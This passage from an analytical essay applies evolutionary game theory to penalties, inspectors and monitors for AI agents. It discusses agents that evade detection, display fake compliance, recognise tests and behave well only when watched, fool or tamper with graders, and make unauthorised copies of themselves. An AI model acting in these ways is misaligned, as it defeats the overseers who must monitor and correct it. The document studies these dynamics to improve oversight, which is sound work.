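$$x=\frac{V-2pF}{C}.$$

If $V<C$, the population settles at that share, or at zero if the formula gives a negative number. A lone hawk among doves now earns $V-pF$ while the doves earn $V/2$, so dove passes the first part of the ESS test when $pF>V/2$. When $pF=V/2$, the two tie, but dove passes the second part of the test because a dove earns 0 against a hawk, while another hawk earns $-C/2$. Restraint is therefore an ESS when $pF \ge V/2$.

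With $V=4$ and $C=10$, hawks make up 40 percent of an unpoliced population. An expected penalty of 1 reduces that to $(4-2)/10=20$ percent, and an expected penalty of 2 removes them. Under the smaller penalty, every agent, including the hawks, averages 1.6 per encounter instead of 1.2, because there are fewer fights. These results are the same whether a fifth of the agents always fight or all of them fight a fifth of the time, because enforcers punish the act of fighting rather than the type of agent.

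The threshold $V/2$ doesn't depend on $C$, which matters for software agents that recover quickly from a lost fight and so have a low $C$. With $V=4$ and $C=0.1$, the whole population consists of hawks until $pF$ reaches 1.95. The hawk share then falls from 100 percent to zero as $pF$ rises to 2. A regulator who tried half the necessary penalty on such agents would see no effect and might conclude that penalties don't work.

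The threshold depends on $V$. An expected penalty of 2 is enough to deter hawks when the resource is worth up to 4, but with $C=10$ it would still leave 40 percent hawks when the resource is worth 8. As a flat penalty rises, it therefore stops seizures of less valuable resources before those of more valuable ones.

Only the product $pF$ appears in these formulas, so catching half of all hawkish acts and imposing a loss of 4 for each works as well as catching one in a hundred and imposing a loss of 200. But $F$ is limited, because an operator can't lose more than it owns and a lineage can't lose more than all its copies. If $F$ can't exceed 20, enforcers have to catch at least one hawkish act in ten to match those examples.

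*Using lessons from criminal justice research to improve conservation law enforcement research* explains that deterrence theory in criminology considers the speed of punishment as well as its likelihood and severity. Speed also matters for selection. If an agent gains 5 percent on its rivals in each monthly round of copying, and a fine takes a year to arrive, the agent will have grown by about 80 percent relative to them by then.

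Penalties can also make the hawk share depend on the harm to outsiders, $h$, which had no effect on it in the unpoliced game. Suppose victims can sue the operator for exactly what they lost. If $h=5$, hawks disappear when victims win compensation for at least 40 percent of hawkish acts, because the expected compensation per act is then at least $0.4\times5=2$. If $h=1.5$, hawks keep a 10 percent share even if victims always win compensation.

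### Penalties on the wrong agents

Suppose enforcers also punish doves by mistake, with probability $q$ per encounter and the same loss $F$. A dove among doves then earns $V/2-qF$ and a lone hawk earns $V-pF$. Restraint is an ESS when

$$(p-q)F\ge\frac{V}{2}.$$

With $V=4$ and $p=0.5$, a monitor that never punishes doves needs a penalty of 4 to eliminate hawks. If $q=0.1$, the penalty has to be 5, and each dove loses 0.5 per encounter to mistaken punishment, leaving it with 1.5. If $q=0.4$, the penalty has to be 20, and each dove loses 8 per encounter to mistaken punishment, four times what it earns by sharing.

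Agents in that last population would be better off with no policing at all. Without it they would average $V/2-V^2/2C$. With the smallest penalty that removes hawks, they average $V/2-qV/2(p-q)$. The second figure is larger only if

$$q<\frac{V}{V+C}\,p,$$

which for $V=4$ and $C=10$ means that $q$ must be below two-sevenths of $p$. People outside the contest may still prefer the harsh policing, because it ends the damage to them whatever it costs the agents.

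When $p=q$, hawks and doves lose the same amount, so no fine, however large, changes the hawk share. This would happen with a monitor that flags any agent deleting many files, if restrained agents delete as many files in ordinary work as aggressive ones do in fights. If $q$ is larger than $p$, raising the fine helps the hawks. This can happen when an enforcer relies on agents' own reports, because a restrained agent that logs its accidents risks penalties that a secretive agent avoids. A larger fine therefore reduces the hawk share only if the monitor penalizes hawks at least slightly more often than doves. How well a monitor can tell them apart from noisy signals is a separate problem.

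Some sanctions, such as a ban on everything built from the same weights, hit restrained agents by design. Ke, Yu and colleagues (2025) model this in *Adaptive Punishment in Social Dilemmas* with a parameter for how well punishment is targeted. Cooperators who meet defectors receive compensation when the parameter is positive and lose along with the defectors when it is negative. In their model, punishment grows stronger while defection is common and weaker as cooperation spreads.

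One example is the game of Chicken, also called hawk-dove. With the payoffs used here and no punishment, 37.5 percent of the population would cooperate. When targeting is slightly off, at $-0.2$, punishment raises that share to half. At $-0.4$ there are two stable outcomes, one in which half cooperate and another in which nobody does. At $-0.8$ the punishment rises to its maximum and cooperation dies out, so collective punishment with targeting this poor leaves less cooperation than no punishment would.

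### When inspectors run out of time

So far $p$ has not depended on the number of hawks. But a team of human investigators can handle only a limited number of cases, so its chance of catching any particular hawk falls as the number of hawks grows.

Suppose that each agent has one encounter per round, and that in each round inspectors can catch hawks amounting to at most 5 percent of the population. Each caught hawk loses $F=3$. If hawks make up less than 5 percent, inspectors catch them all, and the expected penalty is 3, well above the threshold of 2. If the hawk share $x$ is larger, then $p=0.05/x$ and the expected penalty is $0.15/x$. With $V=4$ and $C=10$ the hawks' advantage becomes

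$$f_H-f_D=2-5x-\frac{0.15}{x}.$$

Setting this to zero and multiplying by $x$ gives $5x^2-2x+0.15=0$, so

$$x=\frac{2\pm\sqrt{4-3}}{10}=0.1\ \text{or}\ 0.3.$$

At a share of 8 percent, the hawks' advantage is about $-0.28$ and they decline. At 20 percent it is $+0.25$ and they spread. At 40 percent it is about $-0.38$, because fights among hawks now lower their payoff, and they decline again. The system is therefore bistable. With the same inspectors and fine, hawks die out if their starting share is below 10 percent and settle at 30 percent if it is above.

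Restraint is an evolutionarily stable strategy here because inspectors always catch aggressive agents when they are rare. Its invasion barrier is 10 percent, meaning that aggressive agents die out only if they start below that share of the population. If a newly released aggressive agent starts at 12 percent, the inspectors cannot bring its share back down.

They could do it with temporary help. If inspectors can catch a share $m$ of the population, the hawks' advantage is zero where $Cx^2-Vx+2mF=0$. That equation has no solution when

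$$mF>\frac{V^2}{8C},$$

which is 0.2 in the example. At $F=3$, raising capacity from 5 to 7 percent of the population is enough to make hawks decline from any starting share. Once they fall below 10 percent, the extra inspectors can go home. The crime-policy scholar Mark Kleiman recommended something similar for police forces under the name "dynamic concentration". As *Insurance Fraud in Korea, Its Seriousness, and Policy Implications* summarises it, the authorities warn potential offenders, then come down quickly and heavily on a few violators, until the population tips from high violation to low.

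Other models have a similar tipping point. In *First carrot, then stick*, an institution has a fixed budget per head for rewarding cooperators and punishing defectors. Above a certain budget, full cooperation becomes stable, but an unstable mix of cooperators and defectors also appears, and populations with fewer cooperators than that mix don't reach full cooperation. *Modeling the Underlying Dynamics of the Spread of Crime* also derives a threshold between a low-crime and a high-crime equilibrium. The number of active criminals in its models responds more to the rate at which people give up crime than to the rate of imprisonment. If that carries over to AI agents, getting operators to rewrite an agent's instructions may reduce the number of high-impact agents more than removing individual copies would.

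A favourable starting mix doesn't help when the penalty is too small. With $F=1.5$ in the example above, hawks would invade even if inspectors caught every one. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (August 2026) reported simulations of AI companies, users and regulators that adapt to one another. With weak rewards and penalties, the populations reached the same non-cooperative outcome from all 64 starting mixes.

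### When inspectors respond to incentives

Inspectors also decide how hard to look, and they may look less when there is little to find. The inspection game models this. The political scientist George Tsebelis used it to illustrate his "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", which is treating an opponent who reacts to you as a fixed risk like the weather. Calculating a fine from a constant $p$ is an example of this fallacy.

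*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) gives the standard version of the game, with citizens and inspectors. Here, an operator of AI agents takes the citizen's place. An operator that offends gains $g$ but loses a penalty $F$ if an inspector checks. An inspector loses $k$ for each check and earns a reward $r$ for each offence it finds. The penalty is larger than the operator's gain ($F > g$), and the reward is larger than the inspector's loss from checking ($r > k$).

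If inspectors check a share $y$ of operators, offending pays when $g>yF$. If a share $x$ of operators offend, checking pays when $xr>k$. The only equilibrium is the point at which both sides are indifferent:

$$x=\frac{k}{r},\qquad y=\frac{g}{F}.$$

The size of the fine affects how often inspectors check operators, but not how often operators offend. Let the cost of a check be $k=1$, the inspector's reward for finding an offence be $r=4$, and the gain from offending be $g=2$, which is what a lone hawk gains over its neighbours when $V=4$. With a fine of 5, inspectors check 40 percent of operators and 25 percent of operators offend. If the legislature doubles the fine to 10, inspectors check only 20 percent, so the expected penalty remains 2 and 25 percent of operators still offend. Offending falls only if checks become cheaper or finding an offence becomes more rewarding. Software that reads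 an agent's logs for a tenth of the cost of a human inspector would reduce the offending rate to 2.5 percent.

People who copy their more successful peers don't settle at this equilibrium. When offences are common, checking is worthwhile, so more inspectors check. Offending then stops being worthwhile and becomes rare, so fewer inspectors check and offending rises again. Ishikawa and Fontanari show that in very large populations this cycle never ends and that offending averages $k/r$ over each cycle, whatever the fine. Large fines make the peaks in offending higher, because inspections fall further between them.

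Finite populations behave differently because chance eventually eliminates either the offenders or the law-abiding citizens. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, with half the citizens offending at the start, and ran each setting 100,000 times. Offenders nearly always died out when the fine was either very large or barely above the gain from offending, and were most likely to take over when it was in between.

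In these simulations, a large fine works because it makes inspectors slower to change their behaviour. A person copies a more successful peer with a probability equal to the difference in their payoffs divided by the largest difference possible in the game, and a large fine raises that maximum. Offenders who get caught still switch almost at once, but inspectors, who have much less at stake, hardly ever change what they do. Offenders therefore disappear before the inspectors relax. This result depends on how the model scales imitation, and real inspectors may not slow down when a legislature raises fines. With a light fine, the cycle passes close to a state in which every inspector checks. If chance leaves the inspectors there, offending is no longer worthwhile and dies out, but too slowly to be much use as a policy.

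Both results also depend on offenders never coming back. The simulated citizens only copy one another, so once the last offender has gone, nobody can reintroduce the behaviour. With AI agents, however, every retraining introduces new variants. If inspectors have stopped checking by then, the first aggressive variant will go unpunished.

The simulations with very few inspectors seem to contradict the capacity example, in which rare hawks died out. When inspectors are extremely scarce, the starting share of offenders decides the outcome, whatever the size of the fine. Offenders die out if they start above $k/r$ and take over if they start below it. The results differ because inspectors behave differently when there is little to find. In the inspection game, they lose money on each fruitless check, so they give up, and offenders then spread unpunished. In the capacity example, they keep looking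 and have enough spare time to be certain of catching the few hawks there are. While aggressive agents are still rare, a regulator therefore does better by paying inspectors to keep checking than by paying them per catch.

Ke and colleagues' model, which has no individual inspectors, shows a similar problem. If defecting against a cooperator is tempting enough, punishment that weakens as cooperation spreads never eliminates the defectors. When cooperators weaken punishment as much as defectors strengthen it, cooperation can settle at half the population and rises no further.

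Matching the punishment to the offence does not necessarily reduce crime. *A double-edged sword* compared uniform and graded penalties in an evolutionary inspection game. Graded penalties resulted in more criminals over a large range of temptations to offend. Punishers who put in less effort lost less payoff by punishing, but they also earned smaller rewards.

### Developers racing under sanctions

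A further complication with penalizing developers is that the conduct a regulator wants to stop may be what wins the market. Since 2019, The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Tom Lenaerts and others have studied this with evolutionary models of companies racing to dominate a field through AI. The first of these models appeared in *To regulate or not* (2019). Han, Pereira and colleagues added sanctions in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020).

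Two companies race towards a goal that takes many rounds to reach. In each round, a company either pays for precautions and moves one step, or skips them and moves $s > 1$ steps. The companies share a small market income each round in proportion to their speed. The first to reach the goal takes a large prize, which they split if they tie. If a company wins or ties after skipping precautions in every round, it has a probability $p_r$ of suffering a setback and losing everything it has earned. Companies copy the strategies of more successful ones.

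When the prize is much larger than the market income, only $s$ and $p_r$ matter. Two unsafe companies finish $s$ times as fast as two safe ones, and each keeps its winnings with probability $1-p_r$. They therefore earn $s(1-p_r)$ times as much per round, so skipping precautions is better for both when $p_r<1-1/s$.

What spreads depends on a different comparison. Suppose a company is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival. An unsafe company takes the whole prize from a safe rival and half of it from an unsafe one. A safe company gets half from a safe rival and nothing from an unsafe one. That gives the unsafe company three times as many prizes, at $s$ times the speed, so unsafe development spreads when $3s(1-p_r)>1$, or $p_r<1-1/(3s)$. If skipping precautions makes a company 50 percent faster, the results are:

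| Risk of a setback | Better for both companies | What spreads |
|---|---|---|
| below 33% | unsafe | unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | safe | unsafe |
| above 78% | safe | safe |

Enforcement is needed only in the middle row. Han and colleagues added safe companies that punish an unsafe rival by slowing it down, which also slows the punisher somewhat. A punisher might report the rival to the authorities or the press, or refuse to share knowledge with it. These sanctions reduced unsafe development in the middle range, most of all when they slowed the rival a lot and the punisher only a little. Even an inefficient sanction could work. If it stops both companies completely, punishers have the advantage over unsafe companies across the whole middle range, because the unsafe company can no longer reach the prize.

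Taking away an unsafe company's income for any round in which it is caught had little effect. In the paper's main example, the two companies share 4 a round from the market and the prize is 10,000, so the fine is tiny compared with the prize. The $V/2$ threshold applies here too, with the prize as $V$.

The same sanctions do harm in the top row of the table. With a setback risk of 20 percent and a speed of 1.5, two unsafe companies earn $1.5\times0.8=1.2$ times as much as two safe ones. Strong sanctions that burden the punisher little still make safe companies dominant, so the extra 20 percent is lost. Rewards that speed up safe companies avoided this side effect but were usually less effective than sanctions in the middle range. Han and colleagues therefore suggest rewards when nobody knows the risk of a new technology and sanctions when the risk is clearly high.

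The speed in the top row is harmless to the companies, but the calculation includes no losses for anyone else. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives some support for leaving others out, arguing that many of the worst risks of advanced AI may fall first on its developers and immediate users. That does not describe agents that damage bystanders well. If outsiders also lost two-thirds as much as the developer in every setback, the 20 percent gain would vanish, since $1.5\times(0.8-0.2\times\tfrac23)=1$. A regulator who counts only the developers' losses will therefore treat some harmful speed as harmless.

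Regulators rarely know early on which row of the table applies. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a scheme meant to avoid this problem by letting companies choose whether to promise to develop safely. Only companies that break their promise are punished, either by the other company or by an outside institution. A company that refuses to promise can take risks without punishment, but it gains no speed advantage over companies willing to commit, because they also skip precautions when competing against it. In the model, the scheme largely spares low-risk innovation and reduces unsafe development in the middle range more than punishment alone does. Someone must still detect broken promises, because one strategy in the model is to promise safety and then skip the precautions.

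In *Trust or Check?*, a newer paper from the same research group, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) model users who repeatedly decide whether to adopt a developer's AI system and whether to pay to check it. If users always adopt and never check, safe development is stable only when the penalty for unsafe systems exceeds the extra cost of safety (0.5 in the main example). Users who check can deter unsafe development even without such a penalty, because a safe developer earns 3.5 a round from them for ten rounds, while an unsafe one earns about 4 once and then loses the customer.

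Bashir and colleagues then set the penalty at 0.1, too low to work by itself, and varied the cost of a check. When this cost was low, all developers became safe. When it was 0.5, an eighth of what a safe system is worth to the user, safety rose and collapsed in cycles. When it was 1, users stopped checking, developers turned unsafe, and users abandoned the technology. Low-cost checks can therefore make up for a low penalty, provided that the users who check are the ones the system would harm.

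All these models assume that companies respond to payoffs roughly according to the formulas. Fernández Domingos and Han tested this on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026). They analysed the choices of 338 participants, who played in pairs as rival companies competing for a prize of 100 over an average of about nine rounds. Skipping precautions made a company 50 percent faster and earned it more in every round, but a winner that had done so could lose everything. The chance of that loss grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had skipped precautions, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

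Raising the maximum from 60 to 90 percent made no detectable difference to how often people played unsafe. In the full statistical models, however, when the two companies were level and the participant had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the rival had just played unsafe. Participants who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. These patterns came from exploratory analysis after the planned tests had found nothing, and they don't establish cause. But they suggest that a sanction on one company can also restrain its rival, by removing the example the rival would have followed.

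The penalty's design may explain part of the null result, because the penalty grew with the number of violations but a single violation was enough to win the whole prize. Against a rival that plays safe for all nine rounds, a company that also plays safe earns 59, made up of 9 from the rounds and half the prize. A company that plays unsafe just once finishes half a step ahead and earns 110.4. Even at the highest penalty setting, its chance of losing everything is only a ninth of 90 percent, or 10 percent, so its expected payoff is about 99. That chance would have to be about 47 percent to make a single violation unprofitable.

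## Imperfect monitoring and selection for agents that only look restrained

In the race experiment, the penalty was too weak to make a single violation unprofitable. Monitors that judge agents from noisy evidence have a similar weakness, because small violations are profitable and hard to see. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, analysed this weakness in an economy where policing happens through market prices. Restraint can survive there if buyers know exactly what each machine will do, but with any noise, the only stable economy is one that produces nothing for people.

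### An economy of self-copying machines

The economy has a fixed supply of electricity and many firms, each running one machine. A machine turns electricity into output, which can be new machines or goods for people. Each machine's AI has a fixed number $h$, which means that the first $h$ units of output become new machines with exact copies of that AI, and the rest becomes goods. Machines last one round, so each must build one replacement to keep the stock constant. The efficient, restrained machine therefore has $h=1$. A machine with a higher $h$ makes more copies of itself and leaves fewer goods for people. People control the machines only through firms, which decide how much electricity each machine gets and can unplug it.

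Suppose that a machine with $e$ units of electricity makes $4e/(1+e)$ units of output and that the economy has 1,000 units of electricity. People get the most goods when there are 1,000 machines. Each machine then makes 2 units of output, one to replace itself and one for people. With 3,000 machines, each gets a third of a unit of electricity and makes 1 unit of output, just enough to replace itself. Total output rises from 2,000 to 3,000 units, but people get nothing.

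When buyers can read $h$ exactly, prices can keep the economy efficient. Suppose machines with $h$ up to 1 sell for the price of a unit of goods, and those with a higher $h$ sell for nothing. A firm with an $h=1.5$ machine must then build 1.5 worthless copies before it gets any goods. At the efficient state's electricity price, which is 1 in this example, running the machine as usual would cost 1 and yield half a unit of goods, so the firm unplugs it. Ely and Szentes prove that no self-promoting machine makes more than one copy under these prices, so the efficient state is stable. But transparency is not enough if buyers don't act on it, because there is also an efficient equilibrium in which all machines sell for 1, and there the $h=1.5$ machine gets its usual electricity and grows by 50 percent a round.

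When buyers know nothing about $h$, all machines sell for the same price and get the same electricity, so self-promoting machines always invade the efficient state. The only stable equilibrium is the one with 3,000 machines, all built to make only machines. Electricity and machines are both free in this equilibrium, so firms lose nothing by running them. No other design can grow faster, because no machine has enough electricity to build more than one copy. A restrained machine would grow at the same rate as the rest, so this state is not quite an ESS as defined earlier, but selection does not bring restraint back.

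### How small deviations get past a precise signal

In the third case, buyers see a noisy record of how many machines the seller's machine built. The record equals the true number plus an error between $-a$ and $a$. An efficient machine's record therefore lies between $1-a$ and $1+a$. If everyone believes that all machines are efficient, buyers attribute any record in that range to error and pay the full price. Only a record above $1+a$ shows that a machine is self-promoting.

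Ely and Szentes assume the worst for the deviant, namely that all copies with such a record are lost. A machine with $h$ slightly above 1 then still leaves at least

$$h\,G(1+a-h)$$

surviving copies on average, where $G(x)$ is the probability that the error is at most $x$. An efficient machine leaves 1. The derivative with respect to $h$ is their Equation 9,

$$G(1+a-h)-h\,g(1+a-h),$$

where $g$ is the probability density of the error. The first term is the gain from building slightly more copies, and the second is the loss from a slightly higher chance of detection. As $h$ approaches 1, the first term approaches 1. The second approaches $g(a)$, the density at the very edge of the error's range, which is zero if the density is continuous. For a small enough deviation the gain therefore always exceeds the loss.

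To put numbers on this, let the density peak at zero and fall in a straight line to nothing at $-a$ and $a$. A machine that builds $1+\delta$ copies then has a chance $\delta^2/2a^2$ of detection, as long as $\delta$ is no larger than $a$. With $a=0.1$:

| Extra copies, $\delta$ | Chance of detection | Surviving copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 1.0009 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 2% | 2% | 0.9996 |
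| 5% | 12.5% | 0.92 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.55 |

Halving a deviation halves the gain but quarters the risk, so in this example every deviation below about 2 percent invades. A signal ten times as precise, with $a=0.01$, easily stops the 1 percent deviant, but a machine that builds 0.01 percent too many copies still leaves 1.00005 copies.

A heavier penalty has the same limitation. If the lineage loses ten times as many copies per detection, the range of successful deviations shrinks from about 2 percent to about 0.2 percent. However large $F$ is, the expected penalty $pF$ is too small to stop a small enough deviation from succeeding.

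However, better monitoring greatly slows the invasion. With $a=0.1$, the fastest-growing deviant takes about 140 rounds to double relative to efficient machines. With $a=0.01$, it takes about 14,000, or more than a thousand years at one round a month. Ely and Szentes's proof shows which equilibria are stable, but not how long the change takes. If monitoring keeps improving, the catastrophic equilibrium may be too far off to matter.

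### Testing the assumptions

The argument holds only if deviations can be arbitrarily small. If designs differed in steps of 2 percent or more, the efficient machine in the example would be safe. The hawk-dove game gave such a simple threshold partly because it has only two strategies. Restraint in real agents seems closer to continuous. A developer can set the weight on an impact penalty at 0.50 or 0.49, and an agent can delete one file too many or a thousand.

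The argument also assumes that the density of the noise falls smoothly to zero at the edge of its range. If every error between $-a$ and $a$ is equally likely, the density at the edge is $1/(2a)$. With $a=0.1$, buyers then catch a 1 percent deviant 5 percent of the time, so it leaves only 0.96 copies and dies out. Efficient machines resist small deviations under this kind of noise whenever $a$ is below one half. But real measurement errors mostly tail off, so the assumption is fairly safe.

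The assumption about what buyers believe is less safe. Buyers who think all machines are efficient have no reason to reject one with a record of 1.095, but a regulator could still reject it. Suppose $a=0.1$ and the regulator destroys all copies with a record above 1.09 instead of 1.10. An efficient machine then loses 0.5 percent of its copies to mistaken punishment and leaves 0.995 copies on average. The 1 percent deviant loses 2 percent and leaves 0.990. No other design does noticeably better than the efficient one, and people only have to order replacements for the missing half percent.

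A noisy signal can protect restraint if someone is willing to punish a few machines that are probably innocent. Competitive buyers won't do this, for much the same reason that inspectors paid per catch stop checking when offences are rare. The catastrophe in Ely and Szentes's model is therefore better evidence against relying on prices than against imperfect monitoring in general. However, the regulator needs to know the efficient level and how the noise is distributed, and few regulators of AI agents know either.

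The small deviant's advantage depends on exact copying, which the model assumes. With $a=0.1$, the best deviant gains only about 0.5 percent a round, so the advantage disappears if developers reset one in every 200 of its copies to the approved design. But retraining that makes successors slightly more self-promoting would have the opposite effect, even if pricing made every deviation costly.

Successors may also differ from their parents by much more than 1 percent. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models systems that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each system gets. In that model, fitness need not rise over time, but it approaches the highest level the systems can reach if fitness is bounded and every system has at least some minimum chance of producing a line of successors just like itself. Without reliable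 copying, a small advantage may never accumulate over generations.

### Checking code, limiting copies and requiring approval

Reading a machine's code would restore the transparent case only if it revealed exactly what the machine will do. Ely and Szentes think people may be unable to predict a machine's choices even when they have its code. That seems realistic for neural networks, and an inspection that only estimates $h$ is another noisy signal.

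Checking whether two files are identical is easier than estimating $h$. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. An operator that runs only files with approved fingerprints can therefore exclude even the smallest change to the weights. This check doesn't help if the approved design was already self-promoting, or if agents pick up aggressive methods from notes and prompts that the fingerprint doesn't cover.

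With a limit on copies, operators also don't need to estimate $h$. If they let each machine have only one running successor, a machine that builds 1.01 successors gains nothing. Counting running copies is much easier than judging dispositions, at least on computers that the operator controls.

A limit on the population's average conduct is weaker. Cadotte shows that selection can push an average above its certified limit while every agent behaves as before. Suppose that 90 percent of agents make unauthorised copies in 1 percent of their jobs and the other 10 percent do so in 5 percent of theirs. The average is 1.4 percent, below a limit of 2 percent. If the ratio of riskier agents to the others grows by 10 percent each round, the average exceeds the limit after 12 rounds.

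Müller, Steels and Szathmáry would go further and put all reproduction of AI systems under central human control. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, this control must be "absolute and complete". Such control would stabilise Ely and Szentes's economy, because a deviant could never have more running copies than people had approved. Rana and Singh point out that regulators first need a reproducible way to tell which deployments can evolve enough to warrant it.

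A leaky veto may be worse than it looks, because unauthorised copies can accumulate even when each unauthorised lineage dies out. In Cadotte's example, an operator lets a coding agent copy itself for large tasks. A few copies start new ones outside the authorised environment, and monitors remove these fast enough to end each lineage. The total number of unauthorised copies can still grow without limit if the authorised population keeps expanding. Suppose that authorised agents increase by 10 percent a round, that one in a thousand of them makes an unauthorised copy each round, and that each unauthorised copy leaves 0.8 successors. There will eventually be one unauthorised copy for every 300 authorised ones, or about 3,300 for a population of a million. To limit their number, people have to limit the growth of the authorised population or the rate at which it produces unauthorised copies.

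### Low doses and resistance

The three scientists warn that imperfect control selects for escape. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research illustrates this with antibiotics and pesticides, which have selected for resistant bacteria and pests.

Treatment can select for resistance even at doses too low to cure anyone. Suppose that resistant bacteria grow 1 percent more slowly than susceptible ones without the drug, because resistance uses energy. A dose that slows the susceptible bacteria by 2 percent barely affects the infection, but the resistant bacteria now grow about 1 percent faster than the susceptible ones. Resistance starts to spread when the drug slows susceptible bacteria more than resistance slows resistant ones, which takes a much lower dose than stopping the infection.

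The hawk-dove game has a similar threshold. Suppose that a hawk can avoid all detection by giving up $k$ of its payoff per encounter, for instance in time spent covering its tracks. Once the expected penalty $pF$ exceeds $k$, evasive hawks do better than ordinary ones and replace them. Raising $pF$ further has no effect, because evasive hawks are never penalized. With $V=4$, $C=10$ and $k=0.3$, they settle at $(4-0.6)/10=34$ percent of the population, compared with 40 percent without policing. Restraint is stable only if both $pF$ and $k$ are at least $V/2$ (here, 2). If enforcers cannot make evasion that difficult, evasive hawks will persist and restraint will increase little, however large the fine.

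Chassang (2026) argues in *Interactive Alignment* that weak safeguards are dangerous because they train agents to get around them. An uncontained agent that repeatedly encounters such safeguards can learn how they fail and pass on what it learned in files, prompts or code, much as bacteria share resistance genes. Chassang concludes that laboratories experimenting on agents under weak security put everyone else at risk, and that laboratories that detect serious misbehaviour should also find any files the agent created or used and block other agents from accessing them.

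The comparison with antibiotics has limits. An agent can learn by probing a filter many times in an afternoon, which bacteria can't do during an infection, so resistance could build up faster. A regulator also wants restrained agents to survive, while a doctor wants to eliminate the infection. Even in medicine, a strong dose is not always best, because it can kill the susceptible bacteria and leave any resistant ones already present without competitors.

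Doctors hold some antibiotics in reserve for infections that resist everything else, and Chassang suggests reserving some AI models for monitoring in the same way. If these models are more capable than the widely deployed ones, and other agents rarely encounter them, those agents have little chance to adapt. Everyday policing would remove this advantage, so a reserve monitor would be best suited to occasional checks.

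*Recognition–decision–execution* discusses antimicrobial systems that release a drug only when triggered. Bacteria then face occasional, possibly lethal releases instead of a steady drug level, which changes the kind of selection but doesn't weaken it overall. Surprise inspections might likewise give agents fewer chances to practise evading detection than a permanent filter would, but any agent that could predict the inspections would have an advantage.

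### When pretending costs less than restraint

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) work out when a penalty produces restrained agents and when it produces agents that only look restrained. They compare four heritable types. A self-directed agent devotes all its resources to its own replication. A compliant agent gives up a share $c$ of its offspring to serve people. A display agent is self-directed but gives up $c_D$ to look compliant, and an escape agent gives up $c_E$ to replicate outside human control.

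People evaluate the agents and make a mistake with probability $\epsilon$. An agent that they judge self-directed loses a share $\pi$ of its offspring. Relative to an agent with no costs or penalties, the four types leave these numbers of offspring:

$$\text{self-directed: } 1-(1-\epsilon)\pi,\qquad \text{compliant: } (1-c)(1-\epsilon\pi),$$
$$\text{display: } 1-c_D,\qquad \text{escape: } 1-c_E.$$

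In their example compliance costs 10 percent, display 15 percent and escape 20 percent, and evaluators are wrong one time in ten:

| Penalty $\pi$ | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **0.910** | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 0.3 | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 0.9 | 0.190 | 0.819 | **0.850** | 0.800 |

Compliance wins only if the penalty is between about 0.123 and 0.556. A smaller penalty doesn't offset the disadvantage of complying. Evaluators misjudge some compliant agents and penalize them, which never happens to display agents, so a larger penalty makes pretending the better strategy.

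The range narrows as evaluators make more mistakes. With the same costs, no penalty favours compliance once they are wrong more than about 27 percent of the time. If evaluators made no mistakes about compliant agents, any penalty above about 11 percent would favour compliance, because restrained agents would gain nothing by pretending. Enforcers who want to use a severe penalty therefore have another reason to avoid punishing the wrong agents, besides the waste described earlier.

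These results qualify the claim that imperfect control selects for escape. In Lo and Zhao's example, escape never wins, because a compliant agent leaves 0.81 offspring even under the maximum penalty, while an escape agent leaves 0.80. Control can be imperfect without selecting for escape or display if both reduce an agent's offspring enough. But those reductions may shrink. Müller and colleagues expect that deception, combined with the ability to act, will give AI systems leverage over people and help them replicate. In Lo and Zhao's example, once display reduces offspring by only 10 percent, the same as real compliance, no penalty favours compliance if evaluators make any mistakes.

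In Harris's model, selection favours both capability and deception if a system can add to the computing power it gets for being capable by fooling human evaluators. Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on a well-defined task instead of by human judgement. An objective score would stop agents from gaining by fooling evaluators, but it would also have to count side effects.

Training can produce concealment without any competition between lineages. Lo and Zhao cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. When trainers put strong pressure on the models by penalising misbehaviour visible in this reasoning, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of giving it up. If developers then build on the model that appears to misbehave least, later models may inherit the concealment.

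### Agents that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's ability to tell that it is being tested. An agent with this ability can show restraint during tests without restraining itself in its ordinary work, so it gives up almost nothing to look restrained.

The agents behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face give some evidence that systems pay attention to how people grade them. Lo and Zhao report that much of the activity of roughly 1,200 agents went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Their theories about the grader also spread. Chassang describes one agent that left its mistaken account of the grader on a shared message board, where a later agent with the same task accepted it. Trying to beat a test differs from behaving well only while someone is watching, but both depend on knowing about the test, and agents can evidently pass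 on that knowledge without passing on their weights.

Suppose that a developer tests 100 restrained agents, 100 openly aggressive ones and 100 aggressive ones that recognise nine tests in ten and behave well in those. An unrecognised test catches an aggressive agent half the time, and the developer discards every agent caught. After five tests, about 3 of the openly aggressive agents remain, along with 77 of those that recognise tests and all the restrained ones. After ten tests, almost none of the openly aggressive agents remain, but about 60 of the test-aware ones do. The developer sees fewer and fewer failures, even though more than a third of the remaining agents would cause damage in real use.

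Adding more tests of the same kind is therefore an inefficient way to remove such agents. It would be better to make tests harder to distinguish from real work, or to check real work without warning. If an agent can't tell which jobs someone will check, recognising laboratory tests no longer protects it. Unannounced checks can be rare if the penalty is large enough to make up for it.

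## Punishment by other agents at their own cost

Other agents often notice an aggressive act before any inspector does, because they are its victims or are working on the same machine. They could punish it immediately. But an agent that punishes lowers its own fitness, so selection may remove the enforcers before it removes the offenders.

### The retaliator

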